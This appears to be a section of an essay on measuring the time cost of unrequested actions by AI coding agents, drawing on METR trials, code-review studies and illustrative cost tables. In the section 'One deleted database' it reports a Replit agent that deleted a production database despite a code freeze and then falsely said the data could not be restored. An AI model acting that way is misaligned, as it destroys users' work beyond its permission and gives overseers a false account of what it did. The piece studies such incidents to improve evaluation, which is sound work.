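Users who do notice a problem may still misjudge how much time it took. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, tested this in a randomised trial from February to June 2025, which Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) describe in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. Sixteen developers listed 246 real tasks from software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For nearly every task, a simulated coin flip decided whether the developer could use AI. When AI was allowed, developers mostly used Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

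Tasks took developers 19% longer when they could use AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The developers had predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. At those rates, a task that takes 100 minutes without AI would take 119 minutes with it, but the developers would believe it had taken 80.

The developers' forecasts of how long each task would take correlated fairly well with the actual times (0.64 with AI and 0.59 without). But they misjudged the effect of AI, perhaps because nobody does the same task both with and without it. A developer asked whether an agent's unrequested tests saved time has the same difficulty.

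Cursor's records show that these developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, but Cursor couldn't have known from that figure alone that they were losing time. In the usable screen recordings of tasks where AI was allowed, developers spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output, or roughly 11 minutes of a 119-minute task. One developer complained that the AI had also made "weird changes" elsewhere in the code, which took time to track down and delete. The trial doesn't separate the time spent on such changes from the time spent on faulty code that the developers had requested.

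These results describe early-2025 tools. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports on a second METR trial, which began in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. With AI, tasks took 18% less time for the ten developers who returned from the first trial (confidence interval 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less for the 47 new developers (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero.

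The comparison had also become less reliable. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had kept tasks out of the trial for the same reason. The trial therefore probably left out the people and tasks that AI helped most. METR (2026) considers its new estimate a likely lower bound on the benefit. It also reports that developers who ran several agents at once had trouble reporting how long each task took.

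Satisfaction ratings don't correct for users' misjudgments of time. In *Beyond the Commit*, a 2026 study of GitHub Copilot users, 86% of engineers were satisfied with the tool, but around 60% reported saving less than an hour a week. The correlation between satisfaction and reported savings was weak (0.34). Nearly 400 engineers were very satisfied but reported saving only 30 minutes a week, and over 100 were neutral or dissatisfied but reported saving more than two hours. Both measures are self-reported, so neither shows how much time the engineers actually saved.

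### Time that colleagues spend

An assistant's additions may create work for people other than its user. Fiona Chen and James Stratton of Harvard University studied over 700 software companies from 2021 to March 2026. According to UA.News' *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases*, developers submitted 23% more sets of changes for review after their companies introduced coding agents. Reviewers left 35% more comments on each set, and the share they sent back for changes nearly doubled. The companies didn't complete significantly more of the tasks and features they had planned.

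The average time from submitting a change to merging it rose from 7.03 to 10.48 days, according to TechRadar's *AI agents are great at writing new code*. Most of that time is spent waiting, so the number of comments is a better sign of reviewers' effort. With 23% more changes and 35% more comments on each, the total number of comments would rise by about 66%, though AI agents wrote some of those comments. Chen and Stratton's figures cover everything agents write, so unrequested additions may account for only a little of the extra work.

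Surveys can miss this burden too. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026) asked engineers how many hours their own coding agent had saved or lost them, so the answers leave out time spent on colleagues' AI-generated material. They also leave out mental effort, which 31% of the technical users said agents had increased and 51% said they had decreased. An estimate of the cost of unwanted initiative should therefore count the whole team's time.

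### One deleted database

Averages also hide rare, severe damage. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was trying out Replit's coding agent in what NDTV describes as a 12-day experiment. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, meaning nothing was to change, and had told the agent to show him all proposed changes before making them, according to SFist (2025). The agent nevertheless deleted his production database, which held the live data.

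The agent then told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the database, which was false. Fortune (2025) reports that he recovered the data manually, and his own posts, which LatestLY reproduces, confirm that the rollback worked. Yet the AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), an entry in a public incident database, still describes the data loss as permanent. Anyone grading an incident's severity should wait until the outcome is known and check it with the person affected.

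Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and offered Lemkin a refund. The company began automatically separating test databases from live ones, improved its rollback system and started work on a planning-only mode. These measures limit the damage an agent can do without requiring it to make fewer suggestions.

A single destructive act hardly changes a usage average, so an engineer who watched only the average wouldn't notice it. Suppose an agent carries out 1,000 unrequested acts, users keep the results of 700, and one of the other 300 destroys a database. The share kept is 70.0%, and without the destructive act it would be 70.1% (700 out of 999).

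### An estimate for 1,000 unrequested acts

Converting each outcome into time gives a very different result. The numbers in this table are invented. The severe case could be a deleted database that takes one person a working week to repair.

| Outcome | Number of acts | Time lost per act | Total time lost | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | 700 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Dismissed | 200 | 10 seconds | 0.6 hours | 1% |
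| Undone | 99 | 5 minutes | 8.3 hours | 17% |
| Severe damage | 1 | 40 hours | 40 hours | 82% |
| All | 1,000 | 2.9 minutes on average | 48.8 hours | 100% |

One act accounts for about 82% of the total. Halving the number of dismissals would save about 17 minutes. If the agent asked for permission before the 20 most dangerous acts, and each answer took 30 seconds, users would spend 10 minutes answering and could avoid the 40-hour loss.

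The total is also very uncertain because it depends on a single event. If severe cases happen independently, seeing one in 1,000 acts is compatible with a true rate of about 0.03 to 5.6 per 1,000, so the expected total could be from about 10 to 232 hours. A company that saw no severe cases would calculate only 8.8 hours, but it couldn't rule out a rate of 3 per 1,000, which would add 120 hours.

The assumed rate of one severe case per 1,000 acts may be too high. Tang and colleagues studied 16,118 episodes, all involving a visible objection, and found damage that was hard to reverse in 11 of them. If the 300 unwanted acts in the table had the same rate, and each severe case meant 40 hours of lost time, the expected loss from severe damage would be 8.2 hours, still nearly half of the new total of 17 hours. If that rate applies only to the acts that users had to undo or repair, severe damage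 would account for about a quarter of the total.

The zero in the first row is almost certainly too low. Users have to read what they keep, and some of it causes trouble later. Suppose 5% of the 700 kept acts contained a problem that took someone an hour to find and fix. The usage log would still record those acts as successes, but they would add 35 hours and bring the table's total to about 84.

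### Switching off only the initiative

Researchers could get better numbers for such a table by randomly giving users an agent that either does or doesn't take unrequested actions, as in the test of thumbs ratings suggested earlier. This time they would compare users' total working time. The difference would include time lost to interruptions and later repairs, so no one would have to estimate each one.

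METR's trials come close to this design, but they switched off all AI assistance. *How much does AI impact development speed?* (Paradis, Grey and colleagues, 2024) also comes close to it, testing three AI features on 96 Google engineers. Engineers with the features finished a complex task about 21% faster, though the confidence interval was wide and the tools date from summer 2024. These trials measure the combined effect of requested and unrequested help, so a large overall time saving could hide time wasted on additions that users don't want.

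Switching off only the initiative might also avoid much of METR's recruitment problem, because developers who refuse to work without AI may be willing to use an agent that doesn't add unrequested files. The company would have to make sure that the restricted agent still did everything the request required. For example, if a developer asks for a new function, the agent would still need to add any import the function depends on.

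A trial should randomly assign whole teams, because colleagues review each other's code. If only half of a team had the restricted agent, those developers would still spend time reviewing the other half's additions, and the trial would underestimate the cost. Assigning whole teams requires more participants, because ten developers on one team provide less independent evidence than ten developers on ten teams.

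### Weeks of follow-up and a sample of sessions

The trial should follow each change until well after the merge. METR counted time spent before and after review, which includes work on a reviewer's requests but not on a bug that appears a month later. *Evolving with AI* (2026) followed developers' editing logs over a longer period and found that AI users increased their typing by 587 characters a month, compared with 75 for non-users. But the study didn't randomly assign developers to use AI, and people who rewrite unwanted code also type more. The trial should therefore measure an outcome such as total time on a task or time spent on repairs. It should also include people who drop out, and ask for opinions again later, because first ratings can be too generous.

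People should also review a random sample of sessions, including those in which nobody complained. METR's researchers labelled 143 hours of screen recordings by hand, at a resolution of about 10 seconds, and sorted the activity into 27 detailed categories. They analysed the 84 hours left after removing faulty recordings and other problem cases. A study of initiative could use the same method and add a category for finding, reading or removing work the developer hadn't requested.

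The reviewers could ask the developer about each unrequested addition they find, since only the developer can say whether it was welcome. If they checked 400 random sessions and 20 of them contained unwanted additions that nobody had mentioned, the estimate would be 5% of sessions, plus or minus about two percentage points. That would be precise enough to replace the table's zero for kept acts with a measured value.

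A sample of that size would probably contain no severe damage, which would be hard to measure even in a large trial. Suppose one agent causes severe damage once in 1,000 unrequested acts and another once in 2,000. A trial would need about 47,000 such acts from each agent to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The company should therefore record severe cases across all its users, along with the total number of unrequested acts. Public incident databases such as the OECD's can show what kinds of damage occur, but they don't record how many acts caused no damage.

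### Counting the benefit

Unrequested acts can also save time, and a company that counted only the harm would conclude that its agent should never take initiative. In the 1,000-act example, the 700 kept acts would have to save an average of 4.2 minutes to make up for the 48.8 hours lost. Without the severe case, they would have to save an average of only 45 seconds.

The time it would have taken to do the same work by hand can overstate the benefit. In a survey of 349 technical workers, METR (2026) distinguished how much faster people did their tasks with AI from how much more valuable their work became. The median answer was 3 times for speed, but only 1.4 to 2 times for value, depending on the question. METR gives the example of a researcher who uses AI to build an interactive dashboard that would have taken much longer by hand but doesn't matter much to the project. Similarly, an unrequested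 set of tests may be something the developer would have needed a day to write but would never have chosen to. The tests have some value if they catch a bug, but not necessarily as much as a day of the developer's time.

These answers are also self-reported, and METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, gave the lowest estimates of added value. METR had also asked people what they would give up to keep their AI tools for a month, but it considers the answers weak evidence. It suggests taking the tools away from some respondents so that the answers have real consequences. A company could study initiative in the same way by offering to pay users to have it switched off for a month and carrying out some of the offers at random.

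The company could then combine the trial with its record of severe cases. Suppose a trial with no severe damage finds that each kept act saves 3 minutes, for a total of 35 hours per 1,000 acts. Subtracting the 8.8 hours lost to dismissals and undone changes leaves 26.2 hours saved. If the wider record shows one 40-hour case in every 5,000 acts, the expected loss is 8 hours per 1,000 acts, and the initiative still saves 18.2 hours. At one case in every 1,000 acts, users lose 13.8 hours overall. The break-even point is about one severe case in 1,500 acts, and the trial alone would be too small to measure a rate that low.
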